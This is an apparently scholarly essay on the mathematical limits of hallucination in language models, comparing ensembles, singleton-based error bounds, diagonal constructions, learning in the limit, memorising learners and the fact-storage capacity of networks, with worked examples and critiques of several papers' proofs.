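The result rules out one explanation for earlier failures on this puzzle, that language models cannot complete a task with so many steps. It helps less with a question such as when someone was born, because the question does not divide into smaller steps the model can do, and more votes cannot supply a date the model does not know.

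### Ensembles compared with larger models

A developer with plenty of computing power but little training text can train one larger model, or train several models separately and combine their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the two by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The paper finds that combining models can reduce the loss further than enlarging a single model.

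The ensembles average the scores from which each model computes its probabilities. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and only one other token is possible. The geometric means are 0.67 for the right token and 0.22 for the wrong one. They add up to 0.89, so rescaling raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. The ensemble's loss is 0.29, while the average loss of its members is 0.40. Such an ensemble never has a higher loss than its members have on average, because the geometric means never add up to more than 1. It can still do worse than its best member, as it does here.

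The researchers also distilled ensembles of models with 300 million parameters each, by training a new model on text from the ensemble. The new model did better when trained on text that the members had written separately than on text generated from their averaged predictions. The phrase "essentially a single LLM" is literally true of a distilled ensemble, which is one network that answers without a vote. Any advantage that this network keeps from the ensemble does not require several models when answering. However, a lower loss means that a model predicts text better in general, not necessarily that it gives fewer false answers.

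### An impossibility theorem about combining knowledge

According to Michał Karpowicz's theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, no model can do all four of these things when a question requires it to combine knowledge: be truthful, add no information beyond what it knows, reveal everything relevant, and give the best answer its knowledge allows. The theorem might seem to limit ensembles in a different way, since it concerns combining knowledge and does not rest on computability.

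Karpowicz treats the parts of a single model as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge, and gives three proofs. The first uses a theorem about bidders who may misreport what they know, and assumes that their knowledge is independent. The second allows their knowledge to overlap and covers parts that report probabilities. The third concerns the function that transformers use to turn scores into probabilities, and shows that combining scores creates extra confidence.

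The third proof plausibly carries over to ensembles that average scores, with whole models in place of the parts. In the example above, rescaling raised the probability of the right token from 0.67 to 0.75. But this extra confidence also reduced the ensemble's loss below the average of its members, so it does not amount to a false statement. The third proof does not cover a plain majority vote, which does not combine scores. The first proof also fits ensembles poorly, because their members usually have overlapping knowledge and no incentive to misreport it.

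Even where the theorem applies, an ensemble can be truthful at the expense of another desirable property. Karpowicz describes a model that has information about two countries negotiating a trade agreement but not about the outcome. The model can answer that the countries were negotiating and that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz's only objection is that users may find this answer unsatisfying. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of false answers for either a single model or an ensemble.

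## Adding training data

More training data can supply a birthday that none of the models in an ensemble has learned, which voting cannot do. How much this helps with other questions depends on whether the training examples contain any information about their answers. Xu and colleagues construct a worst case in which the examples contain none.

### An ordering that contradicts every prediction

Their Theorem 4 concerns a model that learns to put strings in order. An ordering decides which of any two different strings comes first, as alphabetical order does. The model trains on correctly answered comparisons and then has to compare two new strings. According to the theorem, for every computable model there is a computable ordering on which the model gets the next comparison wrong, however many examples it has trained on.

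The proof builds this ordering two strings at a time. At stage *n*, the model has trained on every comparison among the first 2*n* strings and is then asked whether *s*₂ₙ₊₁ comes before *s*₂ₙ. The proof places both strings after all the earlier ones, in whichever order makes the model's answer wrong.

- **Stage 0.** The model has no examples. Suppose it answers that *s*₁ comes before *s*₀. The construction puts *s*₀ first, so the model is wrong.
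- **Stage 1.** The model has now trained on the order *s*₀, *s*₁. Since the string with the lower number came first, it reasonably answers that *s*₃ does not come before *s*₂. The construction puts *s*₃ before *s*₂, which gives the order *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₂, and the model is wrong again.

The next training set includes the correct order of *s*₂ and *s*₃, so the model can correct that mistake, but it must then order *s*₄ and *s*₅. After 1,000 strings and a million comparisons, the model still gets the next answer wrong.

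The correct ordering here depends on what the learner predicts, which is odd for a truth. The dates of historical events, for example, do not change when a model guesses them. A second model could get this ordering entirely right by running a copy of the first and giving the opposite answer for each new pair. The theorem therefore describes an opponent who knows exactly how one particular model will respond, which is a much harsher condition than a shortage of data.

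Even this opponent forces few errors. Each new pair comes after all the earlier strings, so a model that learns this pattern can correctly compare strings from different pairs. The construction contradicts the model on only 500 of the 499,500 possible comparisons between two of the first 1,000 strings.

A related theorem in the same appendix concerns the task of deciding whether an ordering has a first element, like 0, 1, 2, …, or extends endlessly in both directions. Any finite set of examples fits both kinds of ordering. Whenever the model answers that there is a first element, the construction adds a string in front of all the others. If the model gives this answer infinitely often, the ordering has no first element. If it eventually stops giving this answer, no more strings are added at the front, so the ordering has a first element. In both cases, the model is wrong infinitely often.

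Xu and colleagues also gave their five models from 2023 and 2024 an ordering test, which all five failed. The prompt listed examples of the usual order of binary numbers, up to 8 or 16, with unfamiliar symbols for the digits and for "less than". The failures show that those models reasoned poorly about unfamiliar notation. They are not evidence for the theorem, because the order was simple and fixed rather than adapted to the models' answers, and the examples were in the prompt rather than the training data.

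### Facts that follow no pattern

Suppose that coin tosses, rather than the model's own answers, decide the order within each pair. The order is no longer chosen to make the model wrong, but the earlier pairs still don't help it predict the next one, so it will be right only half the time. Birthdays are similar, since knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, calls such facts arbitrary. It contrasts them with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule.

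A model can learn an arbitrary fact only by seeing it. In Theorem 4, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* tries to calculate how much data this takes. The theorem considers *m* facts, each with a yes-or-no answer chosen at random. It states that a model needs on the order of (*m*/*ε*²) log(*m*/*δ*) examples to get an error probability of at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*.

The proof is wrong. It takes a standard result about how many examples are enough and presents it as the number required. In fact, far fewer can be enough. If each example gives the correct answer to one of the *m* facts, picked at random, the chance that a particular fact is still missing after *n* examples is at most e^(−*n*/*m*). The chance that any fact is missing is at most *m* times this, which equals *δ* when

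*n* = *m* ln(*m*/*δ*).

For a million facts and *δ* = 1%, this is 18.4 million examples, after which a model that remembers them all makes no errors. The theorem's formula gives 184 billion for an error probability of 1%, if its unstated constant is 1. A developer who only wants an average error rate of 1% needs about 3.9 million examples, because guesses are right half the time and the model can therefore miss 2% of the facts.

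The paper is right that the amount of data must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. It also claims that millions of facts would require more data than any feasible training corpus contains, but this does not follow, because 18.4 million short examples are a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

The same paper argues that false statements in the training data set a minimum error rate that even infinite data cannot remove. This is true of a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, but a model that always gives the most common answer can have a lower error rate. If 3% of statements are wrong, independently of each other, the majority of five statements about a yes-or-no fact is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. More data does not correct a popular myth in this way, because the extra text repeats the myth too.

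### Estimating what the data leaves out

Real text mentions some facts thousands of times and others once or never, so a model can miss rare facts even after training on trillions of tokens. Nobody can list the missing facts, but a simple method called the Good–Turing estimate approximates how often new text will state one of them. It uses singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data.

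Suppose ten documents each state one fact. Fact A appears four times, B three times, and C, D and E once each. Three of the ten documents state a fact that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next document states a new fact is 30%. The reasoning is that if we removed one of the ten documents at random, there would be a 30% chance that its fact appeared in none of the other nine. Ten documents are too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure, according to a guarantee cited by Kalai and colleagues.

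Kalai and Vempala use this estimate to prove a lower bound on the errors of a calibrated base model. A base model has been trained to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a chatbot. It is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same frequency, on average.

Suppose 30% of new documents state facts that the training data lacks, and that there are 1,000 such facts among a million statements that look equally plausible. A calibrated model that cannot tell these statements apart generates one of them 30% of the time, because they make up 30% of real text. Only one in a thousand is true, so nearly all of that 30% is false.

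In general, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *F* is the number of true statements, *H* the number of plausible false ones and *n* the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and a singleton share of 30%, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 29% of the time.

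The proof assumes that all the training documents are true, that each states at most one fact, and that they are independent samples from a source that never changes. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt. False statements must greatly outnumber true ones, and the training data must not indicate which unseen statements are true or how common they are. Under these assumptions, the bound does not depend on the model's size or design, so using a larger model that is equally well calibrated does not lower it.

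Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that only repeats statements from its training data makes no errors here. It is badly calibrated, though, because it gives no probability to the 30% of real text that is new. Suzuki and colleagues use a similar memorising learner in their argument. Training after the base stage can also reduce errors while making calibration worse.

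The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about what somebody ate for lunch, half of which might be singletons. A calibrated model would then invent about half of its statements about lunches. Few books and articles are singletons, because many catalogues and websites list them, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same is probably true of published court cases. The bound therefore helps to explain a wrong birthday for someone obscure, but not the fictitious cases in the lawyer's brief. Kalai and Vempala mention one possible cause of invented references, which is a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

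### How slowly the singleton share can fall

The bound would matter little if more data quickly reduced the singleton share. How quickly that share falls depends on how rare the rarest facts are.

Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common fact is proportional to 1/*i*ᵃ. After *n* documents, a fact with a frequency far above 1/*n* has probably appeared many times, and one with a frequency far below 1/*n* has probably not appeared at all. The singletons are mostly facts with frequencies near 1/*n*. The frequency falls to 1/*n* at a rank proportional to *n*^(1/*a*), so the number of singletons grows at this rate too. Dividing by *n* gives their share of the documents, which is roughly proportional to

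*n*^(1/*a* − 1).

| *a* | Singleton share after a hundredfold increase in data, relative to before | Increase in data needed to cut the share tenfold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | 66% | 100 billion times |

For *a* = 1.1, a singleton share of 20% would fall only to about 13% with a hundred times as much data. Reducing it to 2% would take 100 billion times as much, which is infeasible because training sets already contain trillions of tokens. The calculation assumes an endless supply of ever rarer facts. If the supply is finite, the share falls much faster once even the rarest facts have appeared several times.

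Kalai and Vempala remark that, in many datasets of this kind, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. This is a fraction of the distinct items. For *a* = 2, about half of the distinct facts appear only once at any dataset size. The bound uses the number of facts that appear once as a share of all documents, and this share shrinks as the dataset grows.

The formula also depends on the extra data coming from the same source. A developer who has used up the encyclopaedias may turn to personal blogs, which contain many facts that appear nowhere else. The singleton share may then rise as data is added, even though the model retains what it learned from the encyclopaedias.

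### Testing the effect of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts were repeated in the training data. "Monofact" is their word for a singleton fact. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year in each, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%, but these models became less calibrated as the singleton share rose.

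Bigram models also make mistakes because they predict each item from only the one before it. After naming a film and then its director, such a model can continue with the genre of any of that director's films. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding text made fewer errors, though the relationship with singletons was the same.

Miao and Kearns trained four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with seven details each. Each training set had 10,000 biographies, but the share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on fewer singletons generated fewer false biographies and learned faster. This supports the mechanism behind the bound. But because they varied how often facts were repeated and not the amount of data, the experiment does not show how much a larger training set would help.

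Repeating some training examples can also reduce errors without changing the singleton share, by making a model less calibrated. In a test with a singleton share of 27.65%, the smaller T5 model was trained normally for the first two-thirds of its training, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Its rate of false biographies fell by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased errors, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Since today's chatbots are mostly built like GPT-2, the 8–10% figure is probably the better guide, although these GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards.

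Repetition makes the model more likely to bring up facts it has learned well, but doesn't teach it missing ones, such as an obscure person's birthday. After the intervention, the T5 model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often.

### New statements, false and true

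Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but replace calibration with the innovation rate, their term for the probability that a model generates a statement outside its training data.

If there are at most *K* true statements and *U* unseen ones, they prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

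error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*δU*)).

If there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, a model with an innovation rate of 10% has an error rate of at least 9.999% with 99% probability, so nearly everything new that it generates is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

The amount of training data does not appear in this formula, and Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate errors once a model innovates. This is correct for a given innovation rate, but more data can lower that rate, because a calibrated model gives less probability to statements it has not seen as it sees more of the facts.

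They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the error rate closely followed the innovation rate. A human judge and four language models counted a text as an error if it could not be a review. This criterion tests whether the text reads like a review, not whether it is true, so the result is weak evidence about factual hallucination.

Das and Srivastava's result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption often fails in science, because known results make some new hypotheses more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. It treats promising statements as a separate group, each true with a probability between *α* and *β*. The expected ratio of true to false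 statements that a model generates from this group then lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*). If every promising statement has a 10% chance of being true, the model generates nine false statements for each true one on average.

In experiments on designing materials and modifying DNA sequences, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. Removing singletons to prevent errors may therefore prevent some discoveries too. However, the ratio applies to a model's unchecked output, and researchers can use laboratory tests to discard the nine failures. More data can also improve the ratio if it reveals a rule that makes true statements easier to recognise.

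### An endless stream of examples

If the true statements follow a learnable pattern, a model can in principle produce new ones without error. Learning theorists study this possibility as language generation in the limit. Hanneke and colleagues used this setting to show that two successful generators cannot always be combined. The generator sees valid strings one at a time and knows a collection of possible languages, but not which is the true one.

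Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable collection of languages (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some generator makes only finitely many errors, whichever language is the true one (recounted in Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*).

For example, let the possible languages be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and let the true one be the multiples of 6. If the first example is 60, the generator can produce 120 and 180, because these are valid whether the true language is the multiples of 6, 10 or 60. If the next example is 18, the generator can switch to multiples of 6, the largest number that divides both 60 and 18. It never makes a mistake, but until it sees 18 it produces only multiples of 60, which are a tenth of the language.

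In this example the generator soon covers the whole language. For some other collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method avoids errors only by generating a vanishingly small share of the valid strings. A later method by Kleinberg and Wei guarantees at least half of them in the long run, for every countable collection. No method can guarantee more, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the examples, which could make up the other half.

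This result does not conflict with the bound on calibrated models, because the generator does not have to match the frequencies in real text and can keep to strings that are certain to be valid. The result also sets no limit on how long the generator takes to stop making errors, and provides no way to tell when it has made its last one. Producing any valid string is also not enough for a user who wants a particular person's birthday.

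Panigrahi and colleagues let a generator make infinitely many errors, as long as they are rare enough. If it errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the errors never end, but there are only 1,000 of them in the first million steps. On some collections, a generator can make its error rate fall to zero in this way but cannot stop making errors. For every rate above zero, such as 10%, there is also a collection on which a generator can reach that error rate but no lower, even with endless examples. All these collections are uncountable. Because a generator can lower its error rate by repeating a few correct strings, Panigrahi and colleagues also test the case where repetition is banned, and they still find such a collection for every rate.

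Allowing errors does not always improve coverage. For one of the paper's collections of languages, a generator can stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of the language, and allowing errors does not raise that share, no matter how many are allowed.

On the hardest collections of languages, a generator may never produce a valid string. One such collection contains every infinite set of positive whole numbers. Whenever the generator outputs a number, an adversary permanently excludes it, then shows the smallest number not yet shown or excluded. The true language consists of exactly the numbers shown, so every output is wrong. This language depends on the generator, just as the ordering in Theorem 4 depends on the learner.

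As with the adversary that defeats combined generators, a program can carry out these steps if the generator is a program. So every program that generates strings fails completely on some language that a program can recognise. Because there are only countably many programs, there are only countably many such languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore guarantees a generator that eventually succeeds on all of them, but that generator cannot be a program.

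## Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

The adversaries in the last section choose the truth to defeat one particular learner. Suzuki and colleagues also allow the worst possible truth, but they measure how often a model is wrong on questions drawn at random from a fixed source. Their Theorem 21 shows that a single training procedure makes the probability of an error arbitrarily small for every ground truth, given enough correct examples from the same source.

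Let *S* be a random prompt from a distribution *μ*, and let *F*₀(*s*) be the set of acceptable outputs for the prompt *s*. The error probability of a model *h* is

Pr(*h*(*S*) ∉ *F*₀(*S*)).

The theorem is that for every *μ*, and for any *ε* and *δ* above zero, some number of examples is enough to bring this probability below *ε*. The examples are random, so an unlucky set may fall short, but the probability of that is at most *δ*. The same number of examples is enough for every truth, even one that no program can compute. In effect, Suzuki and colleagues replace "no errors" in Xu and colleagues' fundamental question with "an error probability below *ε*", which changes the answer from no to yes.

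### How both results can be true

Every model still fails on infinitely many inputs when the truth is the worst possible one (Theorem 8). The two theorems are compatible because infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suzuki and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers. Suppose a random process produces the number *k* with probability (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹, so 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, and so on. The numbers from *m* upwards are infinitely many, but their total probability is only (1/2)ᵐ, which is less than one in a million when *m* = 20.

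The errors in Theorem 8 follow the same pattern. The model in position *k* is certain to be wrong only from the *k*-th input onwards, so a model far enough down the list can be right about every input that people commonly type.

More training data has the same effect. Suppose the numbers stand for prompts, and a learner memorises the correct answer to each prompt it sees but gets all others wrong. After 1,000 random examples, it has almost certainly seen prompts 0 to 6, so its error probability is at most 1/128. After a million examples, it has almost certainly seen prompts 0 to 16, and this upper bound falls to 1/131,072. At both stages, it still gets infinitely many prompts wrong.

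Xu and colleagues offered Theorem 2 in reply to the objection that a single error per model could be negligible. The reply works only if "negligible" refers to the number of errors, because infinitely many errors can have a total probability so small that no user ever sees one.

### A learner that memorises its examples

The proof of Theorem 21 uses a learner that Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer, which is much like the one above. It stores every training prompt and its answer in a table. If a user's prompt is in the table, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string.

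The proof divides the permitted error probability *ε* into two halves.

1. **Long prompts.** Every prompt has a finite length, so very long ones must be rare. Choose a length *n* such that prompts of more than *n* characters have a total probability below *ε*/2. The learner may get all of these wrong.
2. **Rare short prompts.** Only a finite number *K* of strings have at most *n* characters. Set aside the least likely of them, as many as possible while their total probability stays below *ε*/2. The learner may get these wrong too.
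3. **All other prompts.** Each remaining string has a probability of at least *ε*/(2*K*). If one had less, so would all those already set aside, and adding it to them would still keep the total below *ε*/2.

The chance that a particular remaining string is missing after *m* examples is at most e^(−*mε*/(2*K*)), and the chance that any of them is missing is at most *K* times this. That equals *δ* when

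*m* = (2*K*/*ε*) ln(*K*/*δ*).

This calculation is nearly the same as the one for a million random facts in the previous section, except that it allows for some prompts being more likely than others.

The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable, that the examples are drawn independently, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the examples, and that the acceptable answers don't change over time. Suzuki and colleagues admit that perfectly correct data is a strong assumption, and say it is essentially enough if the most frequent answer to each prompt is acceptable. A learner would then need more data, because it would have to see each prompt several times and choose the most frequent answer.

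They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, but the theorem does require a supply of correct answers, even when the truth is uncomputable. If the prompts ask whether programs halt, for example, it requires correct answers about randomly chosen programs, and no general method can produce such a supply.

Theorem 21 is compatible with the singleton bound of Kalai and Vempala. Suzuki and colleagues set that bound aside as a result about training data that differs from the real world, but, like Theorem 21, it assumes that training documents and new documents come from the same source. Das and Srivastava note that a calibrated model's error rate is roughly the probability that a new document states an unseen fact. The memoriser's error rate is at most the probability that a new prompt is absent from its table. Both probabilities fall towards zero as the data grows, though possibly very slowly.

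### Knowing in advance how much data is enough

Suzuki and colleagues distinguish two versions of their guarantee, both for the same learner. In the uniform version, a developer can calculate, before collecting any examples, how many are sufficient for a whole family of distributions. The developer must know something about the length of prompts, for example that at least 99.5% of them have no more than 20 characters. Without such knowledge, only the non-uniform version holds. Some number of examples is still enough for each distribution, but that number varies between distributions and the developer does not know it beforehand.

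No learner, however clever, can provide the uniform version for all distributions. If a developer decides on a million examples, the questions might come from two million equally likely prompts with unrelated answers. At least half of the prompts would be missing from the training data, and the learner could only guess at their answers. Suzuki and colleagues prove this with a no-free-lunch theorem, a type of result showing that no learner does well on every possible truth.

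The non-uniform version is useful because a developer can check the result. They can draw 1,000 new prompts and use the fraction missing from the table as a good estimate of the greatest error probability the memoriser can have. The learner in Theorem E3 had to be right about every input, and its samples could never show whether it had succeeded.

### Why the proof is not a training plan

The uniform version requires far more data than current training sets contain, which is about 10¹³ tokens. With 26 letters and a space, there are 4.4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters. For an error probability of 1% and a 1% risk of an unlucky training set, the formula above gives about 6 × 10³² examples. Suzuki and colleagues use a slightly looser formula, which rounds the number of strings up to 27²¹ (about 10³⁰) and gives 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples.

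Even these figures apply only if hardly any prompt is longer than 20 characters. "What is language?", an example in the paper, already has 17. For prompts of up to 100 characters, the leading term rises to about 4 × 10¹⁴⁴.

In the worst case, no other learner could succeed with much less training data. If all strings of up to 20 characters are equally likely and their answers are unrelated, any learner with 2.2 × 10²⁸ examples has seen at most half of the strings, so its expected error probability is at least one half. Suzuki and colleagues state this limit for training sets up to twice as large, but the theorem they rely on does not cover the larger sets. With twice as many examples, a memoriser would have seen about 63% of the strings.

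Suzuki and colleagues reply that these numbers do not mean language models need so much data in practice. They kept their assumptions as weak as those of the diagonal proof so that nobody could say they had avoided the difficulty by assuming an easy truth. They use the memoriser only to show that an impossibility proof about all inputs does not imply a high error rate. They also say that developers have to exploit the properties of natural language, since otherwise no method will do much better than memorising. In slides about the paper, they call their worst-case analysis "too pessimistic for typical scenarios".

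This reply is convincing on the narrow point that the diagonal argument sets no minimum above zero on the probability of an error. But Suzuki and colleagues also conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, and the advice in the slides is simply to keep improving both. That advice does not follow from the theorem. A shortage of 10³⁰ examples is a data problem that nobody can fix, so their own no-free-lunch result describes a limit on learning from examples that is just as real for a developer as a limit on computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also lists the number of examples required as a separate obstacle from computability. How serious this obstacle is depends on how much structure real questions have, which the theorem leaves out by design.

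### All inputs or the average error

Xu and colleagues discuss average error in an appendix that compares their work with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, find a model whose error rate is at most *ε*, whatever the distribution of inputs.

Xu and colleagues point out that the set of all computable functions is not PAC learnable. Kalai and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to learn a family of functions in the worst case is determined by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family includes every combination of yes and no answers. The computable functions have no such largest number, because a program can store any finite combination of answers in a table, so no fixed number of examples is enough to learn them.

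Xu and colleagues say this does not answer their question, although they could have used it as another impossibility result. PAC learning allows some errors and limits the learner's running time, whereas they ask whether a model can be free of errors however long it trains. They do not disagree with Suzuki and colleagues about the mathematics. Both groups accept that no amount of data fixed in advance is enough for every distribution, and Theorem 21 avoids this limit by letting the amount depend on the distribution.

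The standard of Xu and colleagues is sometimes the more lenient one. They give the example of a learner that, like the first machine in the non-union theorem, predicts zero for every input it has not seen. It may make a million mistakes before it has seen all the nonzero values, but it makes none afterwards, so by their definition it does not hallucinate. The same definition counts a model as hallucinating if it has one permanent error, even on a string that nobody types.

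Their practical reason for caring about every input is safety. They argue that without aids such as human control or a knowledge base, language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically, because errors there are "very likely to be unacceptable". They accept occasional inaccuracies where speed matters more than precision, and they list measuring the risk of hallucination as an open problem. They also acknowledge that their theory offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective. Whether a system is safe enough depends on how likely its errors are and how much harm they do. The theorem covers neither, so it cannot support the safety claim by itself.

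Suzuki and colleagues defend average error by analogy with Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, which describes how far one can compress a long random message if a small risk of failure is acceptable. Suppose a coin that lands heads 10% of the time is tossed 1,000 times. A code that covers only the sequences with at most 130 heads can record the result in about 553 bits instead of 1,000. It covers fewer than one in 10¹³⁴ possible sequences, yet it fails only about once in a thousand uses, because the other sequences hardly ever occur. Engineers accept such codes, and Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be negligible in the same way, though they grant that this depends on the application.

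The comparison shows that counting failures is a poor guide to risk, but it is less reassuring about chatbots. Coin sequences are not chosen to defeat the code, and the coin's bias stays fixed, whereas users can choose prompts that cause errors, and the kinds of prompts they send can change over time. An encoder can also recognise a sequence that has no code and send it uncompressed, while a person reading a fluent false answer may have no sign that it is wrong.

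### Hostile users, new questions and costly errors

A hostile user chooses prompts deliberately. Even if a model errs on only one ordinary prompt in a million, an attacker who finds a failing prompt can use it every time. Finding one for the memoriser is easy, since almost any string of random letters will be missing from its table. Xu and colleagues ask whether a model must fail on some prompts, which is the right question when the user is an attacker. But their theorem concerns a truth constructed for the proof, so it does not show that an attack on a real model would succeed.

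A memoriser that answered "I don't know" instead of returning an empty string would never tell the attacker anything false. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how large a class of inputs a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it may abstain but must still never answer falsely. The memoriser would answer only finitely many prompts, although these could include nearly everything that ordinary users ask.

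The guarantee weakens when people start asking different questions. If no prompt becomes more than *c* times as likely as before, the error probability is at most *c* times its old value. An error probability of 0.1% can grow to 1% if some prompts become ten times as common. For prompts that never occurred before, such as questions about a new law, no finite *c* exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

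Bowen Xu, in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), centres his reply to both papers on this point. He argues, against Xu and colleagues, that a large enough training set could in theory contain every input of realistic length. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare when the training data matches later questions, but he denies that this holds in an "open world", where the future may differ from the past and nobody knows all the tasks beforehand. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every morning and so expects food on the day it is slaughtered.

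He separates errors of memory, where a model contradicts its training data, from errors of generalisation, where it extrapolates wrongly from experience. He argues that errors of memory can be corrected but errors of generalisation are inevitable. Refusing to generalise doesn't solve the problem in his view, because a system that has learned 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2, which the memoriser cannot do.

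This is a fair objection to applying Theorem 21 to chatbots, whose users constantly ask new things. However, his conclusion is stronger than his argument. He shows that past data cannot guarantee correct answers to new questions, but that does not mean errors must occur, and he does not estimate how often they would. In arithmetic, for example, a learned rule does carry over to examples nobody has seen.

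Rare but serious errors are a problem even when nothing changes. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns drug doses for infants. A model with an error probability of 0.1% could get all of these questions wrong and all the others right. Theorem 21 offers a partial remedy because it holds for every distribution, including one that consists only of questions about infant doses. A developer can therefore set a separate error limit for that category and collect examples specifically for it. If the worst possible error costs *C*, an error probability below *ε* keeps the average cost per question below *Cε*. If that error costs ten million dollars, keeping the average to one cent would require an *ε* of one in a billion.

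## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

The memoriser in the proof of Theorem 21 stores its examples in a table that can grow without limit. A neural network has to fit everything it learns into a fixed number of parameters, so it can get a fact wrong even if that fact appeared many times in its training data.

### Counting tables of facts

The counting argument about yes-or-no functions of short inputs also applies to arbitrary facts. There are 2ᵐ possible tables of answers to *m* yes-or-no questions, but *c* bits can fully specify at most 2ᶜ different models. If *c* = *m* − 20, these models can reproduce fewer than one in a million of the possible tables.

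Lemma 1 of *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* is based on this argument. It measures a model by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. The proof also includes the claim that the expected error can become arbitrarily large if the truth is complex enough. This is wrong for yes-or-no questions, because even a model that has stored nothing gets about half of the answers in a random table right.

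A finer count shows how many errors a shortage of bits makes unavoidable. A model with half as many bits as there are questions could store half of the answers and guess the rest, which would make it wrong 25% of the time. Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows how much better it could do. For nearly all tables, an error rate of *ε* requires at least

1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

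bits per question. With half a bit per question, the lowest possible error rate is 11%. An error rate of 1% still takes 0.92 bits per question, so tolerating a few errors saves little space.

Developers can raise this limit by adding parameters, because a large enough model can store any finite table, whereas the limit from the diagonal argument applies to models of every size. The lemma still rules out a model that holds every fact in an unlimited domain, but a training set contains only finitely many facts.

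The argument also applies only to tables chosen at random. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a programmer could write any particular set of facts into a model's design, and the model would then need no trainable parameters. Researchers therefore measure capacity with randomly generated data.

### Bits per parameter

A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information, but trained models store much less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. These details can be combined in about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways, so each person takes about 47.6 bits to specify.

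The researchers calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct details. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits of information. A model that gives the right date a probability of one has stored all 16 bits, one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 15, and one that gives every date the same probability has stored none. The calculation leaves out the phrases that connect the details.

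After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their depth and width, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits made no noticeable difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Junk text in the training data also reduces how many useful facts a model can hold. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before each useful passage, similar to the name of a trusted website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

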